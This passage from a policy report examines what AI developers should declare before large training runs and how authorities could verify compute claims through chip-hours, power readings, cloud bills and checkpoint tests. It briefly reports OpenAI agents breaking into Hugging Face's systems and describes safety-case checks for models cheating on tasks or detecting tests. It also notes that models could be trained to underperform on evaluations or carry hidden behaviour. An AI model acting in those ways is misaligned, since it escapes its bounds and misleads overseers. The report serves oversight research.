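States drafting an AI treaty could also learn from Iran's suspension. The IAEA put its deadline in a technical document that governments could amend without a vote in parliament. This made the rule easier to update but gave Iran an excuse to drop it. An AI treaty could put the duty to give notice before training in its main text, put thresholds and forms in an annex that is easier to change, and forbid any state to suspend either part unilaterally. A government could still break such a treaty, but it would find it harder to claim it was following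 an older version.

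## What the declaration should contain

Every field in a declaration takes the developer some work and reveals something about its plans, so an authority should ask only for information that will help someone make a decision. Belfield lists eight items that companies could share before training. *Training Compute Thresholds*, the Joint Research Centre study by Erben and colleagues, lists five. The European Commission expects only two from a provider that accepts the systemic-risk label. Under the US rule proposed in the Federal Register in 2024, BIS would have followed each short notice with questions on at least four topics.

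| Field | Belfield | Erben and colleagues | EU minimum | US follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible entity | Owner of the cluster | Not listed | Not listed | Who owns and possesses the weights |
| Dates | Expected start and end | Shortest and longest duration, milestones, completion date | Not listed | Ongoing and planned training |
| Compute and method | Expected FLOP | Method, assumptions, utilisation, number format | FLOP to two significant figures, and the method | Not listed |
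| Cluster and location | Location, owner, energy source, total computing power | Number and type of chips for each stage | Not listed | Not listed, but companies would declare new large clusters in the notice |
| Data | Description, such as the share of biological sequences and protection against tampering | Amount | Not listed | Not listed |
| Model design | Not listed | Architecture and training recipe | Not listed | Not listed |
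| Expected capabilities | Expected level | Not listed | Not listed | Test results, for models already developed |
| Risk thresholds | Whether the model will approach one | Not listed | Not listed | Other safety and national security risks |
| Monitoring during the run | How the company will watch for surprises | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Security | Physical, personnel and cybersecurity | Not listed | Not listed | Physical and cybersecurity, for the training and the weights |
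| Planned testing | Who will test, with what support and for how long | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The lists differ mainly because they serve different purposes. Belfield wants governments to be able to prepare for a new model. Erben and colleagues chose all five of their items to help the authority check the compute estimate. They cite two sections of Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models as an example of the detail they want. Meta published these voluntarily, but only after training, and left out the timeline and a complete account of the data.

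### What each field is for

None of the four lists includes a named contact, though that may be the most useful field in an emergency. Belfield suggests that the cluster's ownership would show which company is responsible for the training. But developers often rent chips from cloud companies, so the owner may know little about the run. The declaration should name the cluster's owner, the developer, and a person at the developer who can pause the run.

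The compute figure determines which duties apply, and the method lets officials repeat the calculation. Evaluators need the dates to know when to reserve staff. A government can use the cluster's location to determine whether the run is in its territory and which site its cybersecurity agency should help protect. Belfield also asks for the energy source, to estimate emissions. A government may reasonably want this information, but it wouldn't change anyone's decision about the safety of the run, so it belongs in environmental reporting.

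A description of the data can show which specialists to involve. If the data include many biological sequences, for example, the authority may want biosecurity experts to test the model. The developer should also explain how it guards against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data to change the model's behaviour.

The number of parameters is useful mainly for checking the compute figure. Evaluators also need to know what the model will be able to do with its output, since a model that controls a web browser needs different tests from one that only writes text. The European Commission advises providers that contest their classification to describe the tools the model will use, the kinds of input and output it handles and the length of text it can read. These details would be worth including in every declaration, and they reveal less than a full account of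 the architecture.

Some companies have defined levels of dangerous capability, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, at which they promise stronger safeguards. If a developer expects its model to reach one of these levels, the authority can ask whether the safeguards will be ready in time. Because the expectation may be wrong, Belfield also wants companies to explain how they will monitor the model during training. A useful explanation would specify which test results would make the developer pause.

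A government could respond to what a company declares about security by offering help as well as asking questions. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights. Belfield notes that companies may need government support to reach the highest level, which would require them to vet more staff and restrict access to hardware and software.

The authority can use the testing plan to judge whether the developer has allowed enough time. Belfield gives the example of an uplift study, a randomised trial similar to those used in medicine. Such studies provide better evidence than automated tests but cost more and can take longer, so a developer should not leave one until the last week before release.

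### Forecasting what the model will be able to do

Developers forecast a model's capabilities in two steps. They first predict its loss from smaller training runs, usually with a formula of this form:

L = E + A × C⁻ᵇ

L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove, and A and b describe how quickly the rest falls. Suppose the developer of the 100,000-chip run trains three small models with 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP and measures losses of 2.00, 1.88 and 1.80. These losses fit a curve in which E is 1.60 and the rest of the loss falls by 30 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute. At the 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP planned for pre-training, the curve predicts a loss of about 1.68. In practice the developer would need more than three small runs, because a formula with three unknowns can fit almost any three points.

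Errors in this step have a fairly small effect. If the rest of the loss fell by only 25 per cent for each tenfold increase beyond the largest small run, the final loss would be 1.70 instead of 1.68, even though the full run is about 300 times larger.

The developer then has to estimate what a model with that loss can do, which is much harder. Developers usually do this by comparing the losses and benchmark scores of earlier models. According to Erben and colleagues, compute predicts loss well, and it predicts the average score across many tasks well enough to forecast results on existing benchmarks, but it does not reliably predict performance on a single task. An authority often cares most about one task, such as finding security flaws in software. Post-training adds uncertainty because it can greatly improve particular skills with little compute.

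Developers seldom publish their forecasts before training, so outsiders have little evidence of how accurate they have been. Declarations would gradually create that record.

OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, together with other tests, to set capability thresholds, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 1.68 corresponds to a perplexity of about 5.4. This means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between about 5.4 equally likely tokens.

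A developer can forecast perplexity well before training because it follows directly from the loss. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. An authority could make comparisons easier by measuring every model on the same private text and calculating the loss per character rather than per token, since companies divide text into tokens differently. It would still need other tests to measure reasoning.

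### Scoring the forecast afterwards

A forecast filed before training is valuable because the developer cannot adjust it to fit the results. The developer has to name the tests, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts it gets, so that the forecast can be scored. It should also give a range. For example, the developer of the 100,000-chip run might forecast an average of 70 per cent on 20 named benchmarks, with 80 per cent confidence that the result will be between 62 and 78 per cent.

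One standard way to score such a range is to take its width and add ten points for every point by which the result falls outside it. (The multiplier of ten applies to 80 per cent ranges.) A lower score is better. If the model scores 74 per cent, possible forecasts would compare as follows:

| Forecast range | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 to 78 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 68 to 72 | 4 | 20 | 24 |
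| 30 to 100 | 70 | 0 | 70 |

A developer therefore gains nothing by claiming more confidence than it has or by giving a range so wide that it cannot be wrong. One result is weak evidence of a developer's skill, but after ten forecasts, about eight results should have fallen within its ranges.

An authority should be careful about punishing poor forecasting scores. If every inaccurate forecast led to a penalty, developers would have a reason to hide surprising results, which are the ones the authority most needs to see. It would do better to require more frequent tests during the developer's next run. Independent evaluators should repeat at least some of the tests, because a developer that both makes the forecast and measures the result could make the two match.

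### What has to wait until after the run

Before training, a developer can describe its plan but cannot yet report facts such as the actual compute and utilisation, the data the model processed and its measured capabilities. These belong in the later submissions that Erben and colleagues recommend.

The post-run report should also explain each departure from the plan, even if the total compute is as expected. In the 100,000-chip run, the developer could cut pre-training from 3.1 × 10²⁶ to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and double reinforcement learning to 1.2 × 10²⁶. The total would still be 3.7 × 10²⁶, but the model might be much better at reasoning and acting on its own than the developer had forecast. The report should repeat the original figures next to the final ones so that readers don't have to find the earlier notice.

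### Whether to attach a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. A safety case could therefore be due before training.

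OpenAI took up this idea after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company hopes such documents will eventually meet the standard of a safety case.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts of the proposal:

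- **Alignment training.** The developer looks for flawed training tasks that would reward the model for cheating, and tracks whether the model recognises when someone is testing it.
- **Containment.** The developer uses versions of the model saved during training to attack its own isolated environments, then closes any gaps they find.
- **Monitoring.** The developer watches for harmful actions as they happen, keeps records that nobody can alter and has a system that can pause the run automatically.

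The proposal also covers internal review. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone who did not help write the case writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check its claims. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the argument, the company must be ready to pause every affected run. None of these steps appears to involve sending the case to a government.

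OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases.

There is a good argument for attaching a safety case to a declaration, because the other fields describe the run but not why the developer believes it can control the model. An official who read that OpenAI was relying on an isolated environment could have asked how the company had tested that environment. The developer would also have to commit in advance to conditions for stopping.

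A long safety case is useful only if the authority has specialists to read it. It would describe the developer's defences in detail, so a leak could help attackers. It could also blur the difference between notification and approval. If an authority received a safety case, raised no objection and the run then caused harm, the developer could claim that officials had accepted its argument. The argument may also be weak. OpenAI concedes that it is hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

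In the 100,000-chip run, the safety case should come just before reinforcement learning, almost four months after the first notice is due. The developer can test the pre-trained model by then, and reinforcement learning is when the model may use tools and try to achieve goals. A safety case submitted before pre-training would be mainly about preventing theft, because the developer would have no model to test and the model mostly predicts text and takes no actions during pre-training.

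The best compromise is probably for the developer to send a two-page summary a week before reinforcement learning starts. It would include the main argument, the strongest objection from the dissenting report, the names of the reviewers and the conditions for stopping. The authority could then ask to read the full case on the developer's premises.

### The argument for a short form

The European Commission's notice shows how little a declaration can contain. A developer can prepare a short declaration quickly and file it before settling the details of the run. It contains few secrets that could be stolen. Officials can also enforce the requirement more easily, because it is easier to prove that a number is false than that a paragraph is misleading.

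Erben and colleagues warn that information from before training may have limited value for assessing risk, because the model does not exist yet. They advise authorities to match the amount of documentation to what they intend to do with it. An authority with five technical staff, for example, would gain little from a 100-page filing.

The EU notice is too short. It does not have to include the dates of the run, which evaluators need and the developer can easily provide. BIS's approach of a short notice followed by questions would have let officials concentrate on unusual runs, but companies would have had 30 days to answer. A one-page form with the essential fields, combined with a right to request more, would give the authority information it could act on immediately.

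### A sample declaration

The developer of the 100,000-chip run could complete such a form as follows. The first notice is due on 1 February 2027, four weeks before training starts, and the post-run report is due on 5 August. The company and all the test results are invented.

| Field | First notice, 1 February 2027 | Post-run report, 30 July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and contact | Example AI; head of training, with a 24-hour telephone number | No change |
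| Site | One data centre, address given, rented from Example Cloud | No change |
| Dates | Start 1 to 14 March, most likely 1 March; 120 days expected, 97 at the shortest and 156 at the longest | 1 March to 6 July; 127 days |
| Total compute | 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP; range 3.2 to 4.7 × 10²⁶ | 4.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Method | 6 × 2 trillion parameters × 26 trillion tokens, plus 20 per cent for reinforcement learning | 6 × 2 trillion × 28 trillion, plus 6.2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning |
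| Hardware check | 100,000 chips at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (16-bit); 40 per cent utilisation in pre-training, 24 per cent afterwards | 233 million chip-hours of pre-training and 72 million of reinforcement learning, at the expected utilisation |
| Model | Dense; reads text and images; writes text and code; uses a browser and a command line | No change |
| Data | 16 trillion tokens of web text, 5 trillion of code, 5 trillion of books and papers; biological sequences filtered out; no private synthetic data | 7 trillion tokens of code; otherwise as planned |
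| General capability | 70 per cent on 20 named benchmarks; range 62 to 78 | 74 per cent |
| Hacking capability | 45 per cent on a named test; range 35 to 55 | 53 per cent |
| Risk threshold | Company's threshold is 60 per cent on the hacking test; 5 per cent chance of reaching it | Not reached |
| Monitoring | Hacking test every ten days; pause at 60 per cent | 12 tests; no pause |
| Security | RAND level 3, by the company's own assessment | No change; no known breach |
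| Testing | National AI safety institute, for 30 days after training | Began 7 July; results to follow |
| Safety case | Summary due 23 May, a week before reinforcement learning | Summary filed 30 May |
| Departures from plan | Not applicable | Added 2 trillion tokens of code because the model was still improving; pre-training ended a week late |

This page shows the authority that the two calculations agree and that the compute and end date are within their ranges. However, the hacking score was close to the top of its range after the developer added 40 per cent more code to the training data. That would give the institute good reason to concentrate on hacking in its remaining week of tests, even though it doesn't prove the code caused the higher score.

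### Common faults

Vague dates are the easiest fault to correct. If the developer had written "spring 2027", the institute would not have known which of three months to reserve staff for. A developer that is unsure of the date should give the earliest and latest dates it considers plausible, then update them.

Some developers may give a compute figure without explaining how they calculated it. An official who reads only "3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP" cannot tell whether the figure includes reinforcement learning. If the official assumed it did not and added 20 per cent for it, the estimate would rise to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the developer also explains the method, anyone can check the figure in a few minutes.

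Descriptions of data are often too broad to use. "A diverse mixture of public and licensed data" would fit almost any large model, and would not help an authority decide whether to call in a biologist. Companies have reasons to be vague, since Belfield notes that good datasets can give them a commercial advantage and that critics suspect some of hiding copyrighted material. The authority can avoid most of this problem by asking how much of each type of data was used and whether any of the data is hazardous, without asking companies to name their sources.

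In its capability forecast, a developer should at least name one test for each serious risk and predict the model's score on it. The authority cannot check a prediction as vague as "state-of-the-art performance" against the model's actual results.

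## Checking a declaration against other evidence

An authority that receives a declaration has to check whether the developer described the run truthfully and whether it used the declared chips for anything it left out. A company could report a modest run accurately, then train a much larger model on the same chips a month later. Inspectors also need satellite images, sales records or informants to find hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, so some of the rest could be at such sites.

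Suppose that heavier duties apply above 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer of the 100,000-chip run uses 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pre-training but declares 9 × 10²⁵, about 29% of the actual figure. (The example leaves out post-training.) *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) assumes that a developer like this will break a rule only if it expects to keep looking compliant. An imperfect check is therefore enough if it makes the risk of discovery high enough to deter the developer.

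### Comparing the two calculations

The least intrusive check is to compare the developer's hardware-based and parameter-based estimates of training compute, because the authority needs only the declaration and the numbers behind it. *Training Compute Thresholds*, the Joint Research Centre study by Erben and colleagues, would treat a more than tenfold difference between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance.

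A careless developer might falsify only the amount of data, claiming that its 2-trillion-parameter model was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens instead of 26 trillion. The parameter method would then give 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the hardware method would still give 3.1 × 10²⁶. These estimates differ by a factor of about 3.5, well below ten, so the declaration would pass if this were the only test.

A tenfold limit is too generous, because a developer could declare a run of 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP as 9 × 10²⁵ and stay within it. Honest estimates rarely differ by more than a factor of 2, so the authority could ask for an explanation above that level and presume a breach only above a factor of 10.

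A more careful developer would also reduce the utilisation in the hardware formula from 40 to about 12 per cent. Both methods would then give 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing estimates cannot detect this kind of fraud, because every number comes from the developer. The comparison is still worth making for every declaration, since it takes almost no effort and catches honest mistakes.

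### Chip-hours

Checking the false utilisation figure is the first step that would cast doubt on the declaration. Utilisation in language-model training is usually between 20 and 60 per cent. Even at 20 per cent, a cluster running for 216 million chip-hours would have performed 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

A developer with low utilisation may still be telling the truth, since chips can sit idle for most of a reinforcement-learning run and a new cluster may have a faulty network. But at the study's price of $7 million per 10²⁵ FLOP, this developer would have paid for about $218 million worth of pre-training and received $63 million worth. It would surely have noticed within days and stopped to fix the problem.

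The authority could ask for the cluster's logs of tokens processed per second. A run that processed 7.5 trillion tokens in 90 days would average just under 1 million a second, whereas the real run averaged 3.3 million. The developer would have to forge three months of logs to match its declaration, and the engineers who use those logs every day would know they were forged.

The developer could avoid the problem by lying about the chips instead. If it declared 29,000 chips running for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, the total would again be 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and every number would look normal. To disprove the declaration, the authority needs a count of the chips from someone other than the developer.

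### Electricity

Electricity use is one such source. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that each chip draws about one kilowatt. At that rate, the real run would use about 216 million kilowatt-hours, while 29,000 chips would use about 63 million, a difference that an electricity meter would easily show.

The authority needs electricity readings for the cluster itself, because the bill for a whole site may include other customers' machines. Erben and colleagues suggest estimating how many hours the chips ran from the energy records that the AI Act requires, or from companies' environmental reports if those are detailed enough. The developer supplies the energy figure as well as the declaration, so the authority should compare that figure with the power company's records where it can.

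In principle, a meter can also help estimate the number of operations:

operations = energy × operations per unit of energy

A chip that uses one kilowatt and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s gets 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP from each joule. Multiplying this by the run's energy use gives 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

However, the number of operations per joule isn't constant. Baker, Kulp and colleagues explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that it depends on the number format, how often the chip fetches data from memory, its clock speed and how well the site cools it. They think researchers could model the relationship accurately for a known type of work, but inspectors checking a suspicious cluster may not know what type of work it did. A developer that claimed 12 per cent utilisation could say its chips had used most of their power moving data.

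### Cloud providers' records

In the sample declaration, the developer rents its chips from Example Cloud. A cloud company has to know how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because it charges for them. Example Cloud's bill would show 100,000 chips for 90 days, which is enough to disprove the claim of 29,000 chips.

According to Erben and colleagues, a provider could tell the authority what kind of work a customer did and how much. The use of tens of thousands of chips on one fast network for several weeks is good evidence of a large training run. The provider can estimate the amount of computation using the hardware formula with an assumed utilisation. At 60 per cent, the bill for the 100,000-chip run would correspond to an upper limit of about 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the true figure could be much lower. Data on traffic between the chips would give a more precise estimate, but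 still an upper limit.

The check is much weaker when a developer owns its data centres, because the same company keeps both sets of records. A developer can also split its work between several cloud companies, so that each sees only part of the run. The authority would need to combine their records.

The law is a bigger obstacle than the technology. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would often need another government's help. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version in which a developer asks its cloud company to confirm the figures. Honest developers would have little reason to refuse, so the authority could look more closely at any developer that did.

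### The model's performance

The authority can also test the finished model and estimate how much compute a developer would normally need to train it. This requires no access to the data centre. An evaluator can reverse the steps of a capability forecast, using benchmark scores to estimate loss and then loss to estimate compute.

The method would barely help detect the false declaration. The loss curve the developer fitted to its small models predicts a loss of about 1.68 for 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and about 1.70 for 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A slight error in the curve would produce the same difference. Benchmark scores are no more conclusive, since Epoch AI's estimates from them were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

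The developer could also say that it had found a better training method. MIRI assumes a threefold improvement each year, so a 3.5-fold gap is only a little more than a year's progress, and an outsider couldn't easily tell a dishonest company from one that was ahead of its rivals. Distillation from a larger model would be another innocent explanation.

A model's performance is more useful for finding large discrepancies. If a company declared 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that matched the best in the world, the authority would have good reason to investigate. Erben and colleagues suggest spot checks on models that supposedly fall far below the threshold. However, a developer could train its model to do badly on the tests, so evaluators should also look at how it performs for ordinary users.

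### Re-running parts of the training

All the checks so far use evidence from outside the run. In a more intrusive check, the developer proves that its stored checkpoints came from the data and process it declared.

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed an early way to check a developer's training record. For each piece of the record, the developer computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the piece. It then combines these hashes into a single hash and signs it. An inspector can later ask for any part of the record, confirm that it matches the signed hash, and repeat that part of the training.

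Contrary to the proposal's assumption, repeating the same training steps on a large cluster doesn't always give exactly the same model, because small differences in how the chips do the arithmetic accumulate. An inspector therefore has to accept a close match, which makes some cheating possible. Repeating the whole run would also take as much computation as the original. Later methods repeat only a few segments, starting each from one checkpoint and checking that the result is close to the next.

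*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a test that takes less compute and that inspectors can apply to every segment. A language model predicts text especially well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. An inspector can measure the model's loss at a given checkpoint on a sample of the text the developer says it used before that checkpoint. If the loss is no lower than on text the model never saw, the developer probably made up the checkpoint or used different data.

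They tried this on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They also tried it on published checkpoints of three Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. They then tried to defeat their own tests.

| Deception | How it works | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Join the start of one run to the end of another | The parameters jump at the join, and the model shows no memory of the earlier data |
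| Interpolation | Invent checkpoints between two real ones to hide the jump | The invented checkpoints show no memory of the data just before them |
| Subtraction | Claim more data than the model read | A 1 per cent sample revealed that as little as 5 per cent of the data was missing from a segment |
| Addition | Train on extra data and leave it out of the record | The memory test missed it, but repeating the segment revealed it |

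The memory test and related checks require about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training. For an honest declaration of the 100,000-chip run, that would be about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 12 days on 10,000 chips. Repeating segments would require additional compute.

The false declaration is a very large case of data addition. Suppose the developer saved a checkpoint every day and declared 83 billion tokens between consecutive checkpoints, when the model had trained on 289 billion. An inspector who repeated one day's training with the declared data would get weights far from those in the next checkpoint. Choi and colleagues could detect 50 per cent extra data in a segment, and here the extra is almost 250 per cent. The inspector's rerun of one day would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, or three days on 10,000 chips.

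The developer could hand over only the checkpoints from the first 7.5 trillion tokens and present the last one as the finished model. The inspector should therefore confirm that the last checkpoint's parameters match those of the model that customers use.

Choi and colleagues also propose a way to make it harder to invent a convincing training history afterwards. The developer would have to calculate the model's random starting parameters and the order of its data from a hash of the whole dataset. If the developer later changed one document in the record, both would change, and the real checkpoints would no longer match the record.

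#### What these tests miss

A developer can escape detection by adding a modest amount of data to only a few segments. This would have little effect on the compute figure, but the extra data could teach the model something dangerous or plant a hidden behaviour. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the developer cannot fix the data in advance. In the 100,000-chip run, the method could not check about a sixth of the total compute.

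The experiments also used tiny models. A model with 2 trillion parameters is 2,000 times larger than the biggest Pythia model tested. The memory effect grew stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, but it seemed weaker near the end of training. Inspectors also need chips that behave like the developer's, and access to the developer's data, code and parameters, which are among its most valuable secrets.

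Baker and colleagues add that the training code itself could contain a hidden instruction to load ready-made results instead of computing them, so that a repeated segment would appear to match. They suggest requiring code with a standard structure and having an AI model look for suspicious instructions. They describe all these defences as rules of thumb that someone may still get around. Shavit had hoped for tests that would make a false record provably impractical to construct, but nobody appears to have produced one for large models.

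Keeping their tests secret could help the inspectors too. Shavit points out that the developer has to commit to its record before it knows which tests the inspectors will use. The IAEA likewise doesn't disclose all its methods.

### Copies saved by the chips

A developer might keep an honest record of one run and no record of another. Shavit's scheme is meant to prevent this by having the chips themselves store evidence.

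Large models don't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a portion of the parameters. Software built into each chip would pause the chip's work at random moments, save a copy of its portion and store a hash of the copy where the developer couldn't change it. Inspectors would later choose chips at random, read the hashes and ask the developer for a record of the training that produced each copy. They would check the record on a separate set of offline computers that both sides trust. Governments would also have to track every chip from the factory, or the developer could train on chips that nobody knew it had.

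If each chip saved a copy of the model about every ten days, inspectors would probably need to examine only one chip to expose the false declaration. The real run passed the declared total on day 26, so in the remaining 64 days an average chip would save about six copies of a model trained on more data than the developer declared.

A smaller hidden run is harder to find. Suppose the developer used 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for a month, enough for about 10²⁴ FLOP. A randomly chosen chip has a 1 per cent chance of having taken part, and a chip that took part has a 95 per cent chance of having saved at least one copy. The chance that *n* chips all miss the run is:

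(1 − 0.01 × 0.95)ⁿ

Inspectors would have to examine about 240 chips to have a 90 per cent chance of finding it.

Shavit estimated that catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world would take 232,000 chip inspections a year, assuming a world total of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Epoch AI now counts 20.2 million chips. If these were as fast as the chips Shavit assumed, the number of inspectors would roughly double, which would still be a small organisation by international standards.

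But several parts of the scheme don't exist yet. The chip's software would have to identify which part of its memory holds the parameters. It would also have to distinguish AI training from other work that scientists do on the same chips, such as climate modelling. Until it can, some chips would need exemptions, which a developer could misuse. Hundreds of thousands of chips in use in 2023 lacked the necessary security features or might be impossible to upgrade.

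A developer could also declare one long run as a series of short ones. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to begin from random parameters that inspectors can reproduce. That rule works for pre-training, but post-training has to start from an existing model, so the developer should have to name that model and include its record.

### What else the chips were doing

Even when a declaration is true, the authority has to rule out a second run on the same chips. Scher and Thiergart propose subtracting the chip-hours already accounted for from the total. Baker and colleagues show that this is difficult because a chip's utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work and how well engineers have adapted it to the hardware.

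An inspector who doesn't want to miss a hidden run must assume that the declared work was as efficient as possible. The table applies this assumption to an honest declaration of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 216 million chip-hours.

| Highest utilisation the inspector thinks possible | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours left over | Largest hidden run these could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 144 million | 72 million | 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
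| 45 per cent | 192 million | 24 million | 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 40 per cent | 216 million | None | None |

An honest developer could therefore fail to clear itself because the inspector can't rule out a utilisation of 60 per cent. A better estimate of the achievable utilisation would help this check more than a better count of the chips. Inspectors could compare the cluster with similar ones or model its performance in detail, but Baker and colleagues expect significant uncertainty to remain.

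An operation count estimated from power readings can also differ from a correct declaration. If the developer repeated the whole forward pass to save memory, its chips would perform about 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a run that it correctly declared as 3.1 × 10²⁶. The undeclared 10²⁶ FLOP would look like a second run. Developers should therefore report repeated calculations separately, even though they don't count towards the threshold.

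A cheat could also hide a second run by exaggerating how much compute the first one used. It might submit the same work twice or give inspectors a program full of unnecessary calculations that it never ran. Inspectors can look for duplicates and check whether the model is as good as the claimed compute would suggest. Baker and colleagues consider unnecessary calculations the hardest of these tricks to detect.

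#### Recognising the type of work

Suppose the developer that made the false declaration now admits to having 100,000 chips, but says it was using 71,000 of them to answer customers' questions. The authority needs to check this claim without reading the customers' messages.

AI models use chips differently during training than when answering questions. Chips used for training exchange large amounts of data to keep their parameters synchronized, whereas chips used for answering questions mainly receive and send text. Power use also varies in patterns characteristic of the task. An inspector or a trained classifier could compare these patterns with those of known tasks.

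Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to identify the type of work chips are doing if a state was deliberately disguising it and inspectors had only measurements such as power use. It might become feasible if inspectors briefly saw the code, because they could then record what each type of work looks like on those particular chips. Reinforcement learning is probably the hardest type to identify, because the model spends a lot of its time generating answers, much as it does for customers.

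They consider limiting what the chips can do more promising. Inspectors could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128. Chips within a group could exchange data quickly, but the connections between groups would be just fast enough to carry text. Each group could still run a model that answers questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. This would need only small changes to existing equipment and no access to code. It would also prevent the developer from switching those chips to training at busy times, so companies might resist it.

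Inspectors could instead attach devices to the network that record a random sample of the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. The devices would need to read the data, which the developer may have encrypted. The most thorough version would also require changes to equipment right beside the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring might take one device per chip, or millions in total, although one per server rack would be enough if the authority could accept more uncertainty.

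### Six separate layers

No method here is reliable enough for a government to stake its security on. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, propose combining six largely independent layers:

1. Security features inside the chips, such as software that saves evidence of their work
2. Devices that record network traffic
3. Sensors that measure power and other physical signals, together with repeated training segments
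4. Whistleblower programmes
5. Interviews with staff
6. Intelligence gathering by states

Each layer would cover false declarations, undeclared work on known chips and hidden sites. The layers' independence matters because a cheat only has to find one weak point. An authority that could re-run any declared segment but could not account for the remaining chips would be easy to deceive, because a cheat could declare one run honestly and hide another.

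The first layer could give inspectors the clearest view, but it depends on chips whose maker the other side may not trust. Replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. Inspectors could instead add network devices and sensors to existing chips, though these give less precise results.

The layers that rely on people are the easiest to introduce. An engineer on the 100,000-chip run would know that the model had been trained on far more than 7.5 trillion tokens, but might never see what the company told the authority. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read some of their employer's claims in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person, so that managers can't easily prevent contact. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards might encourage employees to report false claims. Separate interviews could reveal inconsistencies even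 if nobody meant to expose the company. These methods depend on how many people know the truth and how loyal they are, so they should work better in a large company than in a small secret project.

### What an authority could use today

| Method | Access needed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the two calculations | The developer's figures | Usable now |
| Checking utilisation against chip-hours | Cluster records | Usable now |
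| Comparing total electricity use | Meter readings for the cluster | Usable now where separate readings exist |
| Cloud companies' bills | The company's cooperation or a legal order | Technically ready, but often outside the authority's jurisdiction |
| Testing performance | Use of the model | Usable now for large discrepancies |
| Whistleblowing and interviews | Staff | Usable now |
| Repeating segments and testing memory | Data, code, parameters and suitable chips | Tested on small models |
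| Counting operations from power readings | Sensors on the chips | Research |
| Recognising disguised work | Traffic or power data, preferably with code | Research |
| Recording devices on the network | Equipment inside the data centre | Research |
| Copies saved by the chips | New software, secure chips and a trusted cluster | Research |

Confidential computing is one of the more developed parts of the methods still being researched. It lets two parties run an agreed program without seeing each other's data, and several chip designers, including Nvidia and Google, have built or announced it. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to evaluate a model confidentially. They still expect skilled attackers to be able to break existing versions, so it is probably secure enough for cooperation between a regulator and a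 company, but not yet between rival states.

In 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Seven would send inspectors to sites, four include some form of cryptographic proof of training, and three would repeat declared work. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors who can't tell what a known site is doing can always have its power cut. That could work under a strict treaty, but a national regulator checking an ordinary declaration would find it much harder to justify shutting down a company's data centre because of an ambiguous reading.

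For domestic rules, current methods are probably enough to discourage most false declarations of this size. The authority should compare the calculations with the chip-hours for every run, and ask for the cloud bill or meter readings when something looks wrong. It should also ask for these records for a random selection of normal-looking declarations, because a careful liar will make the utilisation look ordinary.

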